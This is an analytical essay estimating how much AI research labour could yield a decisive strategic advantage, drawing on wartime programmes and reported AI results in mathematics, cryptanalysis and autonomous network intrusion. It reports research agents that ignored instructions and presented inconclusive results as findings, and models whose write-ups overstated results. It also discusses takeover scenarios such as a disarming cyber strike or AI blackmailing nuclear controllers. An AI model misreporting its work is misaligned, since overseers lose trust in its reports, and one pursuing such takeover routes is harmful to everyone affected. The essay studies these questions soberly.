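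The hardware part of this forecast has held up fairly well. In arithmetic speed alone, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents equal about 5 million A100s. If its capacity tripled every year, as the world's did in 2025, it would pass 30 million A100s around the middle of 2027. The forecast number of researchers is much less certain, because it depends on how much human thinking a token represents. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per brain, 30 million A100s would equal about 9 million brains, a twentieth of Aschenbrenner's 200 million.

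He predicted that a millionfold increase in research effort would make AI research only ten times faster, because researchers would still be short of computing power for experiments. That would be enough to fit a decade of progress in AI software into a year.

Carl Shulman, another researcher on the effects of advanced AI, argued in a 2023 interview that AI research could sustain its own growth, citing the history of chips. Economists led by Nicholas Bloom had found that keeping up the usual rate of improvement in chips took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That is a little over four doublings of research effort, during which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times. If AI systems did the research, each doubling of computing power would also let a developer run twice as many of them. With returns at all similar to those for chips, the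 number of AI researchers would grow much faster than the difficulty of the problems. The comparison somewhat overstates what researchers contributed, since vast spending on factories also helped produce the twenty doublings.

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask more broadly how much extra research it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade. They allow for two kinds of diminishing returns. Discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, and people working in parallel get in each other's way. With both effects included, total research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade, which they round up to 1,000. They then raise it to 10,000 to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, a cautious margin that they did not derive.

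They expect AI to exceed the 10,000-fold requirement easily. By their estimate, the computation needed to run a model of given ability has been falling about tenfold a year, while the hardware available for running models has grown about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI workers at that level of ability could grow 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. In their conservative case, AI research effort grows only fivefold a year after it matches human effort. One passage gives the increase after ten years as ten-billion-fold, but fivefold growth for ten years comes to about ten-million-fold, which is still about a thousand times the requirement.

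A military advantage like those of the past would need far less than this. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the process might begin with 100,000 expert-level AI researchers. They would supply 5,000 person-years in 18 days, and the Manhattan Project's 7,000 to 30,000 person-years in one to four months. If expert thinking were the only requirement, such an advantage would come near the start of the decade MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

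Energy becomes a serious constraint only in the larger scenario. There are about ten million human researchers, so a 10,000-fold increase would mean the equivalent of 100 billion. If each needed one H100, they would require about 6,000 times as much AI hardware as the world had in early 2026. At the power consumption The Decoder reports, that hardware would draw about 67 terawatts, more than 13 times Cannell's figure for world power output. His objection would be a good one if AI software stopped improving, but MacAskill and Moorhouse assume, even in their conservative case, that models become 10,000 times more efficient over the decade.

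If a brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the world's AI chips can already do slightly more arithmetic than the brains of all ten million researchers. AI systems do not yet do all the work of those researchers, so either a brain does more computation than that or current software wastes much of the hardware's capacity.

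## What AI systems have achieved at known cost

The text conversion assumes that a model needs one token to match each token of an expert's thought, while Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain implies about 1,300. In 2026, AI companies and independent testers published results with approximate costs, making it possible to check which figure is closer. That depends heavily on the kind of work, especially on how easily someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

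### The price of a long shot

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), by three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the cost of human and machine attempts at the same problem. Its example is a hypothetical search for a faster way to factorise very large numbers, which would break some widely used codes. Half a dozen experts from different fields of mathematics, each earning $20,000 a month, might come up with one promising idea a year. Their salaries would come to $1.44 million, and the paper puts the cost of one long-shot idea at perhaps a million dollars. It estimates that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

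Machine attempts cost $300 per thousand, or 30 cents each, about 3.3 million times less than the human idea. A machine attempt is therefore better value unless its chance of success is more than 3.3 million times lower. Generous and his colleagues call this "scientific strip-mining" and conclude that a country's advantage may come to depend less on scarce experts than on computing power and energy.

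They restrict the argument to well-defined problems whose solutions are cheap to check. Factorising is an ideal case, because anyone can multiply two numbers and see whether the product is right. Without a cheap check, the cost of generating ideas hardly matters, because somebody has to examine a thousand attempts of which nearly all are wrong. Extending their example shows how quickly the advantage shrinks. An expert on $20,000 a month costs about $120 an hour, and both the human idea and the machine attempts have to pay for their own checking:

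| Cost of checking one attempt | Cost of 1,000 machine attempts | Break-even chance of success, as a fraction of the human idea's |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $300 | 1/3,300,000 |
| $120 (an hour of an expert's time) | $120,300 | 1/8,300 |
| $4,800 (a week of an expert's time) | $4.8 million | 1/210 |
| $1 million (a field trial) | $1 billion | 1/2 |

If every attempt requires a million-dollar field trial, the machine's ideas have to be about half as good as the experts' to compete, even though the machine's ideas cost almost nothing to produce.

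Some of the other problems that Generous and his colleagues put in the cheap category may not belong there, such as the design of shaped charges, which are explosives that focus their force in one direction. A computer simulation can test a design cheaply only if the simulation is accurate, and somebody has to fire real charges to establish that. Their price of 30 cents is also only illustrative. Serious attempts at hard problems cost much more, although still far less than a million dollars.

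### Open problems in mathematics

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten problems whose main questions mathematicians had made no progress on for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens at roughly $2,000, but does not make clear whether this covers one problem or all ten. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) took the $2,000 as the price per problem, and pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success.

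OpenAI's next release, on 6 October, included that information. The company had given a model about 4,000 problems and posted 722 papers in 372 groups, one for each problem on which the model had made progress. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. So people helped mainly by choosing the problems and wording the request, at least until the papers needed correcting. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average effort behind a result as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the version of its chatbot that uses the most computation.

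*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) converts those three hours into very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000. By the paper's count, OpenAI described 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others. Most of the results were general proofs, and only about a fifth were counterexamples, which a machine might find by searching through cases.

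The cost of a result should include the failed attempts. If each failure used as much computation as each success, the 4,000 problems together cost between $400,000 and $4 million. That is $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress, and $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. Even the highest of these figures is less than a month's pay for one of the experts in the Los Alamos paper.

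Under the same assumption, the whole exercise used 4 to 80 billion tokens. At 12 million tokens per person-year, that equals 330 to 6,700 person-years of text. At the top of the range, OpenAI used as much text on mathematics problems as all the expert thinking in a wartime weapons programme would amount to under this conversion.

The model also used enough tokens to test the ratio of 1,300 to one. If it had needed 1,300 tokens to match one of an expert's, its 80 billion tokens would represent only about five person-years of human thought, or 28 hours for each of the 372 results. That is too low to be believable for open problems, 90 of which were among the 500 that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. If each result would have taken specialists two person-years, which is a guess and probably low for the famous ones, the model wrote between half a token and nine tokens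 for each of theirs. For mathematics of this kind, the text conversion is a much better guide than the 1,300-to-one ratio.

The average leaves out a lot of variation, though. OpenAI published nothing on more than 3,600 problems that received similar treatment, and nobody knows whether ten or a thousand times the effort would have solved them. One of the most important results also departed from the usual procedure. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros whose real part exceeds 7/8. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, and earlier mathematicians had ruled out zeros in only a narrowing sliver of the region beyond that line. Leech and his colleagues infer that this proof took far more than three hours of computation.

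The zeta paper is nevertheless easy to check. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the function from Lean's mathematical library, so a specialist can see fairly quickly that it is the right statement. A computer then checks the proof, however long it is. Other papers are harder to check. One, on whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, so anyone checking it by hand has to read all three.

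### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is closer to the military uses that concern people worried about decisive advantages. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature system designed to withstand quantum computers. The other is a faster attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in production.

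The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Willison puts the project's cost at $100,000 in tokens. That is several times the highest estimate for a full solution in the October mathematics release, but a tenth of the Los Alamos figure for a human long shot. He quotes a prompt in which a researcher reminded the model that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit". So people were still pushing the model towards harder questions, which was not necessary with the single prompts used in October.

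The attack on HAWK is easier for outsiders to verify than the attack on AES. A blog post by a cryptographer, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. Anyone with the code can watch it recover secret keys and forge signatures. The AES attack is a subtler gain in speed, so verifying it means examining the argument. A formal proof helps, but an expert often has to confirm that it proves the theorem that matters.

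Anthropic's later work on lattices needed that kind of examination. A lattice is a regular grid of points, and some questions about grids with hundreds of dimensions are so hard that cryptographers have built new codes on them. On 30 November 2026 the company published four papers by an unreleased Claude model, with machine-checked proofs. According to the news site The Record's article *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, one paper describes an attack and the other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems.

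The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than exponentially. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, judged in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the algorithm does not break ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American standards built on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve, and still advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards. A computer had checked the proofs, but people had to work out what the theorem meant for real systems.

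Five days later, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies see no immediate threat to the public, but they brought forward the replacement of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

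This is the closest AI systems have publicly come to what wartime codebreakers did, but it is also the result with the least information about effort. The companies are withholding their methods and exact timelines, and the statement gives no cost. Both companies found weaknesses within a few months, which is some evidence that the work did not depend on one lucky run or one exceptional model. It is much weaker evidence about cost, since both can afford to spend heavily on such tests. Turning a weakness in the mathematics into a working method of reading anybody's messages would also take further work, and the statement does not describe such a method.

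### Breaking into a network

The best record of cost comes from tests of computer intrusion. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute reports on Zero Energy, its hardest "cyber range", or simulated company network. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with help from a security firm. Earlier ranges had contained a weak route for attackers to find, but nobody planted one in Zero Energy.

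GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, took over the network without human help in all 12 runs. The median run lasted 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen before in its ranges.

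Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds on a task that the institute thought might take a human security expert about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long. The task was easier and narrower than taking over a network, but the result suggests that the low prices are not simply due to easy targets.

The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The absence of defenders matters most for the comparison with historical efforts, because it helped make ideas easy to test. In the simulation, a failed attempt used a little computing time, and the model learned what to avoid. Against a guarded network, it might alert the defenders and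 end the operation.

### Research with no answer to check

AI systems do much worse when they must decide what would count as a good answer as well as find one. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI and gave each to an agent that could not look up the findings. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits, further credits for experiments and full web access. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

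The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had understood the questions and proposed directions close to the authors' own. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented inconclusive results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They also ignored explicit instructions, including limits on paper length.

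The agents received criticism throughout, because they had to send their drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the human graders later identified. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Unlike a computer's check of a proof, a reviewer's comments leave the author to work out what to do next.

Money did not limit the agents either. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, although Kirgis and colleagues had encouraged them to use the rest, so doubling the budget would presumably have made very little difference.

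Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a small sample, and that the graders had already answered the question in their own way and knew that an AI system had written what they were reading. They repeated one experiment with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different supporting software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They also list several studies in which agents beat human experts at AI research when the goal was to improve a fixed score. So agents have had both strong and weak results within AI research, and the difference is not simply one between mathematics and other fields.

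A test by Epoch AI complicates that explanation. Epoch asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). In the human technique, an AI system teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The task had a numerical score, yet after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human technique's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. The full report (Owen, 2026) also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results.

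One reason may be that each check was fairly expensive, because testing a new training method means training a model with it. But a computer could also, in principle, verify answers to the more than 3,600 mathematics problems without a published result. When checks are cheap, a developer can pay for many attempts and keep the good one, but this doesn't help if none of the attempts is good.

These failures may not last. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every attempt at the Zero Energy network, which its successors took over every time. The AI Security Institute found that the best model available in April 2026 completed a smaller, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities useful for AI research were improving fast and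 that this progress was becoming harder to measure. However, the newest models still fall short at ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

### Which parts of the wartime work AI could now do

At the $120 an hour implied by the Los Alamos example, the money spent on these systems would have bought very little expert time:

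| Work | Cost | Expert time for the same money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion, median run of GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 | 1.4 hours | Success in every run |
| Open-ended AI research, each paper | Under $1,500, excluding experiments | Under 13 hours | Rejected |
| Mathematics, each problem with progress, failures included | $1,100–$11,000 | 9–90 hours | Mostly full solutions |
| New training method | Thousands of dollars | Days to a couple of weeks | 15% of the human gain at best |
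| Attacks on HAWK and shortened AES | $100,000 | 5 months | Two research advances |

Where AI systems succeeded, they cost a small fraction of what experts would have. But spending more did not reliably bring success, just as more expert labour did not reliably produce a decisive weapon. So it is most useful to ask what share of a historical programme's expert work had answers that somebody could check quickly.

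Much of the work in codebreaking could be checked, since a correct solution turned gibberish into readable German. The calculations behind a bomb design come next. AI systems might do much of that work today, with simulations replacing the committee that answered the Livermore physicists' requests. But those calculations took perhaps 100 to 200 person-years, only about 0.3% to 3% of the Manhattan Project's expert work. The dispute over the Livermore design also shows that checking a design on paper was imperfect.

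Most of the project's experts were trying to make new kinds of plant run, and they tested their ideas by building them. Their work belongs near the bottom of the table of checking costs, where making ideas easier to produce saves little. Better simulations would move some of it up, provided earlier measurements had made the simulations trustworthy. The MIT radar engineers' work falls somewhere in between, because they could learn a good deal by pointing a radar set at the Boston skyline, but only after someone had built the set.

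The hardest decisions in these programmes look most like the work at which the research agents failed. Los Alamos staff gave up the plutonium gun in 1944 and turned to implosion, but the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested stuck with the direction they chose on the first day. An AI system could have done the arithmetic on the V-2's payload in seconds if asked, but the agents were poor at judging whether their own results were worth having.

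Of the historical cases, the conquests least resemble these tests. Cortés and Pizarro had to judge from poor information whom to trust and when to attack, while their opponents reacted to them. They learned whether they were right only by acting. The mathematics and network results don't measure that ability, and the simulated network had no defenders.

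## Why the same amount of thinking may not bring the same advantage

AI systems can already do some kinds of expert work for a small fraction of what experts would charge. But a wartime government that paid for 5,000 expert person-years also had factories, armed forces that could use the results, and an enemy with particular blind spots. An AI project might have none of these, though it would have some advantages that no wartime laboratory had. It might therefore need more or less expert work than the historical figures suggest to gain a similar advantage.

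### Materials and construction

Most of the work on the atomic bomb went into building and running plants, and experts did only 3% to 14% of it. An AI system that finished the design in a week would still need the plants.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, reports that most new factories in China take 10 to 12 months to build, and the fastest take 6 to 9. Western countries usually need two years or more, though American companies can convert an existing car plant in 6 to 10 months.

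Denain and Rivière also compared how fast output grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. The last column of this table extends the later growth rate to a tenfold increase.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about none | 4.65-fold | 1.5 years |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.5 years |
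| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.6 years |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about none | 1.7-fold | 4.3 years |

Robots could eventually do the building, but people have to build the first robots. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Those factories would need 40,000 workers to build them and then 40,000 to 120,000 to run them, which in total is about as many people as the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million robots a year by the end of 2030, but would need unusual luck to exceed 15 million.

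These estimates assume that ordinary engineers and managers are in charge, and AI might do better. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) describes a much more optimistic calculation by Damon Binder. He designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that it could double in size within weeks. But his calculation starts with the robots already in place, so it leaves out the time needed to reach that point.

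An AI project could also choose an advantage that needs little hardware. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, lists breaking ciphers among potentially disruptive advances, and the wartime breaks took only a few hundred expert person-years. Or the project could work through people who already have soldiers and equipment, as Cortés did with the Tlaxcalans. Neither route requires building new plants, but both still depend on someone having the hardware. The codebreakers needed hundreds of machines, and sinking submarines with the help of their decrypts still required ships and aircraft.

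Construction adds other labour to a project and delays the result by months or years, but it does not increase the amount of expert thinking needed. We know roughly how much labour and time it added for the technologies of the 1940s, but hardly anyone has tried to work this out for future technologies. Epoch AI suggests picking one technology, assuming a number of AI workers and their speed, and estimating how long they would need to develop it. Epoch AI could think of only one public example of this, Binder's.

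### Steps that cannot run at the same time

A developer can run a thousand copies of an AI system, but they will not finish a job a thousand times sooner if some steps have to wait for others. Take a project of 1,000 person-years in which a fifth of the work is sequential, meaning that each step needs the result of the one before:

| Who does the work | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| One person | 1,000 years |
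| 1,000 people, if no step had to wait | 1 year |
| 1,000 people, with a fifth of the work sequential | 200.8 years |
| 1 million people, with a fifth of the work sequential | 200 years |
| 1,000 AI copies at 100 times human speed, with a fifth of the work sequential | 2 years |
| The same copies, if a tenth of the sequential work is waiting for experiments | 21.8 years |

A thousand people can do the 800 person-years of divisible work in 0.8 years, but the other 200 take 200 years however many people join in, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Faster thinking therefore helps far more than extra copies do, until experiments become the main delay. In the last row, faster thinking cuts 180.8 years of thinking to 1.8 but doesn't shorten the 20 years of waiting.

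But a fifth is far too high for the wartime programmes. The Manhattan Project fitted at least 7,000 expert person-years into three years, so its longest chain of steps took at most about 0.04% of the expert work. Its managers kept the chain short by paying for extra work. They tried several methods at once and started building plants before the researchers had finished. An AI project could easily do extra thinking, but every extra plant or test site would cost as much as before.

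How much AI could have sped up the Manhattan Project depends on how much of those three years went on waiting for buildings, materials and tests. If waiting took up half the time, AI systems working at 100 times human speed would reduce the other 18 months to less than six days, but the project would still take a year and a half. The Soviet project needed four years even with a description of a tested design, which suggests that waiting may have taken up more than half of the Manhattan Project's three years. Radar was much quicker, and the MIT laboratory had a working test set within two months.

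Scientists who use AI already report this kind of delay. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

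Scientists spend some of the time AI saves them checking its work. Codreanu told Scientific American that 89% of the scientists who save time spend more than a tenth of that time on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. In the magazine's article, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall warns that the researchers recruited their sample through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The survey also records what scientists believe about their own work. It is reasonable evidence that testing has become a bottleneck, but it is a poor measure of how much testing slows research.

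The nearest thing to a rough estimate is a scenario in Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), current AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step would raise it by 15 or 16 times at most. Those fields do very little laboratory work, so the limit for a weapons programme would presumably be lower. Anthropic's researchers present the figures as a scenario built on assumptions, not a forecast.

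Abundant thinking could reduce the time spent waiting for experiments by helping teams choose better ones. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) describes AI agents selecting ideas by weighing how plausible each one is, what it would cost to pursue and how much the answer would reduce uncertainty. If careful selection let a team run one experiment instead of ten in a row, the team would avoid nine rounds of waiting. Nobody has shown how much waiting better selection can remove, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's tenfold allowance for slow experiments was only a cautious margin.

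### Rivals with AI of their own

The Incas had not heard what happened to the Aztecs, and German specialists assured Dönitz that Enigma was secure. Today, anyone who gained an advantage through AI would face rivals who know a good deal about AI and can use it themselves. Only a few countries produce the most capable models, but many groups are close behind, as Pruet and colleagues point out.

The political scientist Alex Weisiger doubts that superior intelligence or speed would make AI decisive in war. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025), written for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, he observes that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. Suppose an attacker must take one of two roads into a city, and the defender has only enough troops to block one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, the attacker will get through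 half the time, however intelligent they are. AI might identify the best available gamble, as German generals did when they attacked France through the Ardennes in 1940, but the gamble could still fail. The French and British could have cut the German army off if they had reacted sooner.

Weisiger accepts that machines could fight faster than people, for example with swarms of drones that overwhelm a local defence. But in Ukraine each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and nets. Modern firepower also destroys equipment so quickly that an army using AI would need constant replacements, so how much its factories could produce would limit what its AI could achieve.

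His argument is strongest for battles between well-armed states and weaker for surprise attacks. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), Jim Mitre of RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, warned a Senate subcommittee that AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". His example was a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with cyberattacks.

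That possibility looks less remote now that GPT-6.2 Astra has taken over the simulated company network in every run. But nobody was defending that network, and defenders can use similar models to find and repair their weaknesses first. Weisiger adds that the most critical systems are not connected to the internet, and that AI has no reliable way to reach them. This separation is a good defence but an imperfect one, since the Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, reached machines that were not online.

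People who expect a decisive advantage reply that a short lead could be enough if progress is fast. If AI made research ten times faster, a five-month lead would bring about as much new technology as four years at the usual pace, which is how long the American nuclear monopoly lasted. This is right about designs but not about equipment, because the leader could not finish a factory in five months even at the speed of fast Chinese construction. It would have to win with software or with equipment it already had.

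A small lead would matter more if AI's abilities improved in jumps. Pruet and colleagues suggest that planning might work this way. Military operations often contain traps, which are moves that look attractive until a planner thinks far enough ahead. If the danger appears only at the eighth step, a system that plans nine steps ahead can set a trap that a system planning seven steps ahead will not notice. A modest difference in computing power would then give one side options that the other lacks.

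### Whether a lead grows or fades

A lead that is not decisive at first could become decisive if it kept growing. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) presents an economic model of how that could happen. In the model, two blocs compete, and one has better AI, uses it more widely and owns more hardware. Wider use generates experience that improves the AI, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income buys more hardware, but imitation tends to close the gaps.

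In the simplest version, in which hardware is plentiful and the technology does not improve itself, the lead grows if

β × ρ > a × b

where β measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, ρ measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use, and a and b are the rates at which the gaps in technology and use would close if left alone. With a and b both at 0.2, for instance, the right-hand side is 0.04. Values of 0.3 for β and ρ give 0.09, and the leader pulls away. Values of 0.1 give 0.01, and the follower catches up.

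Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The follower's economy caught up in about a fifth of them. The leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years in 39% to 62% of them, depending on the head start and how quickly investment adjusted. Longer head starts made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

These percentages depend heavily on one assumption. Some simulations include an intelligence explosion, in which a lead in AI technology reinforces itself. Sytsma drew the number that controls this uniformly at random from between −0.30 and 0.50, and any positive value produces the effect. About five eighths of the runs, or 2,500, therefore had an intelligence explosion built in, and 1,942 of them (about 78%) reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) did. The model is good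 evidence that a self-reinforcing lead would be very hard to close, but we cannot learn from it whether AI progress reinforces itself in this way. Sytsma describes the results as an exploration of possible mechanisms and makes no forecast.

In the model, hardware shortages slow the leader down but may also preserve its lead, because a richer leader can outbid everybody for scarce chips and power. But even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, which leaves the follower time to respond. Sytsma finds, though, that an intelligence explosion is difficult to stop once it is under way.

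Rivals could also prepare in advance. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's new weapons, instead of relying on reaching AGI first. Spying might shorten a lead too. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that fear of a rival's coming advantage could make governments quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were mistaken.

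A leader has to do more thinking to gain an advantage over capable rivals, but nobody knows how much more. The amount depends on how much thinking the rivals do, how soon they discover what the leader is doing, and whether defence is easier than attack for the weapon in question.

### Putting an invention to use

Decrypts are useless if they cannot reach commanders securely, as the British found in spring 1940. Several national security experts interviewed by Pruet and colleagues expected AI to face similar problems. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the US Navy, compared the armed forces to a guest at a feast and said that if "your jaw is wired shut, you can't eat". Mitre made a similar point to the Senate, citing research that found that adopting a new military technology has mattered more than inventing it.

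The political scientist James Fearon explains why adoption is slow in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Suppose an AI system worked out how to make swarms of drones fight extremely well. People would still have to set up factories and production lines, and then form units that could fight with the drones. Each stage takes thousands of small decisions, and the people involved disagree about many of them or know things the planners do not.

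Slow adoption can hurt a defender as much as an attacker. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made progress in detecting submarines ten times faster. By 2040, the science would be where the old pace would have taken it by 2130. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last one first went to sea, detection science would already be fifty years past what planners had expected at the end of that submarine's service.

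The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and an attacker with a method for finding submarines would still have to build a network of sensors and place it across an ocean. But a navy that needs decades to replace its submarines could still lose to an opponent that needs only five years to install the sensors. According to *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots*, RAND's study of AI and future warfare reached the related conclusion that the advantage may go to the side that manages the change best, even if the other side has better algorithms.

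In codebreaking, turning the first breaks into a daily supply of intelligence took at least ten times as much expert labour as the breaks themselves. If other advantages are similar, an estimate that counts the work of invention but not of adoption is too low by a factor of ten or more.

AI systems could do a lot of that extra work themselves. Some advantages also need very little adoption, because their developers can use them directly. For example, a company whose AI could break into foreign networks would not have to retrain an army first. Danzig's remark therefore applies much better to submarines and drones than to computer intrusion.

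### A higher standard of success

The wartime programmes helped to win one war. Dominating the whole world, as Bostrom's definition requires, would mean overcoming several states with nuclear weapons.

Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make this possible. North Korea has 7% of the United States' population and 2% of China's, and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it fairly safe from invasion. He compares wars between great powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which depended on size, strength and skill. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. On this view, even a leader with a hundred times its rival's income, as in many of Sytsma's simulations, might be unable to conquer it.

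The leader could escape the auction by destroying all the rival's nuclear weapons at once. It would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and hidden stores without ever having rehearsed the attack. If the attack required 1,000 independent steps to work, and each had a 99.9% chance of working, it would have only a 37% chance of success. At 99.99% per step, the chance of success would rise to about 90%, still leaving a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. The rival could make the attack harder still by using decoys.

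A nearly perfect missile defence would be another way out, but Fearon notes that a bomb need not arrive by missile. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and a worried government could smuggle small nuclear weapons into its rival's territory and hide them there.

Fearon has no answer to the possibility that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control nuclear weapons. If it could, he doubts that those weapons would even be among the five worst problems. Pizarro gained power over the Inca empire in a similar but less exotic way, by capturing its ruler without first defeating its armies. Nuclear weapons deter invasion much better than they deter someone gaining influence over a government from inside.

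Even a complete military victory might not bring control. Weisiger cites Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States had overwhelming force but could not impose the kind of government it wanted. He also expects people to resist harder if they suspect the messages urging them to cooperate are AI propaganda.

Easy discoveries may also have run out. Chipmaking came to need 18 times as many researchers to maintain its usual rate of progress. If weapons research has followed the same course, 5,000 person-years would achieve less now than in 1940. But new fields bring new easy discoveries, as nuclear fission did after centuries of slow progress in explosives. Pruet and colleagues note that other important advances, including quantum methods for breaking encryption, came as a surprise.

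The higher standard and the shortage of easy discoveries both raise the estimate. The factor of 18 for discoveries was measured for chips rather than weapons. Nobody can measure how much more thinking it takes to dominate the world than to win a war, because no state has ever dominated the world.

### Where AI workers have the advantage

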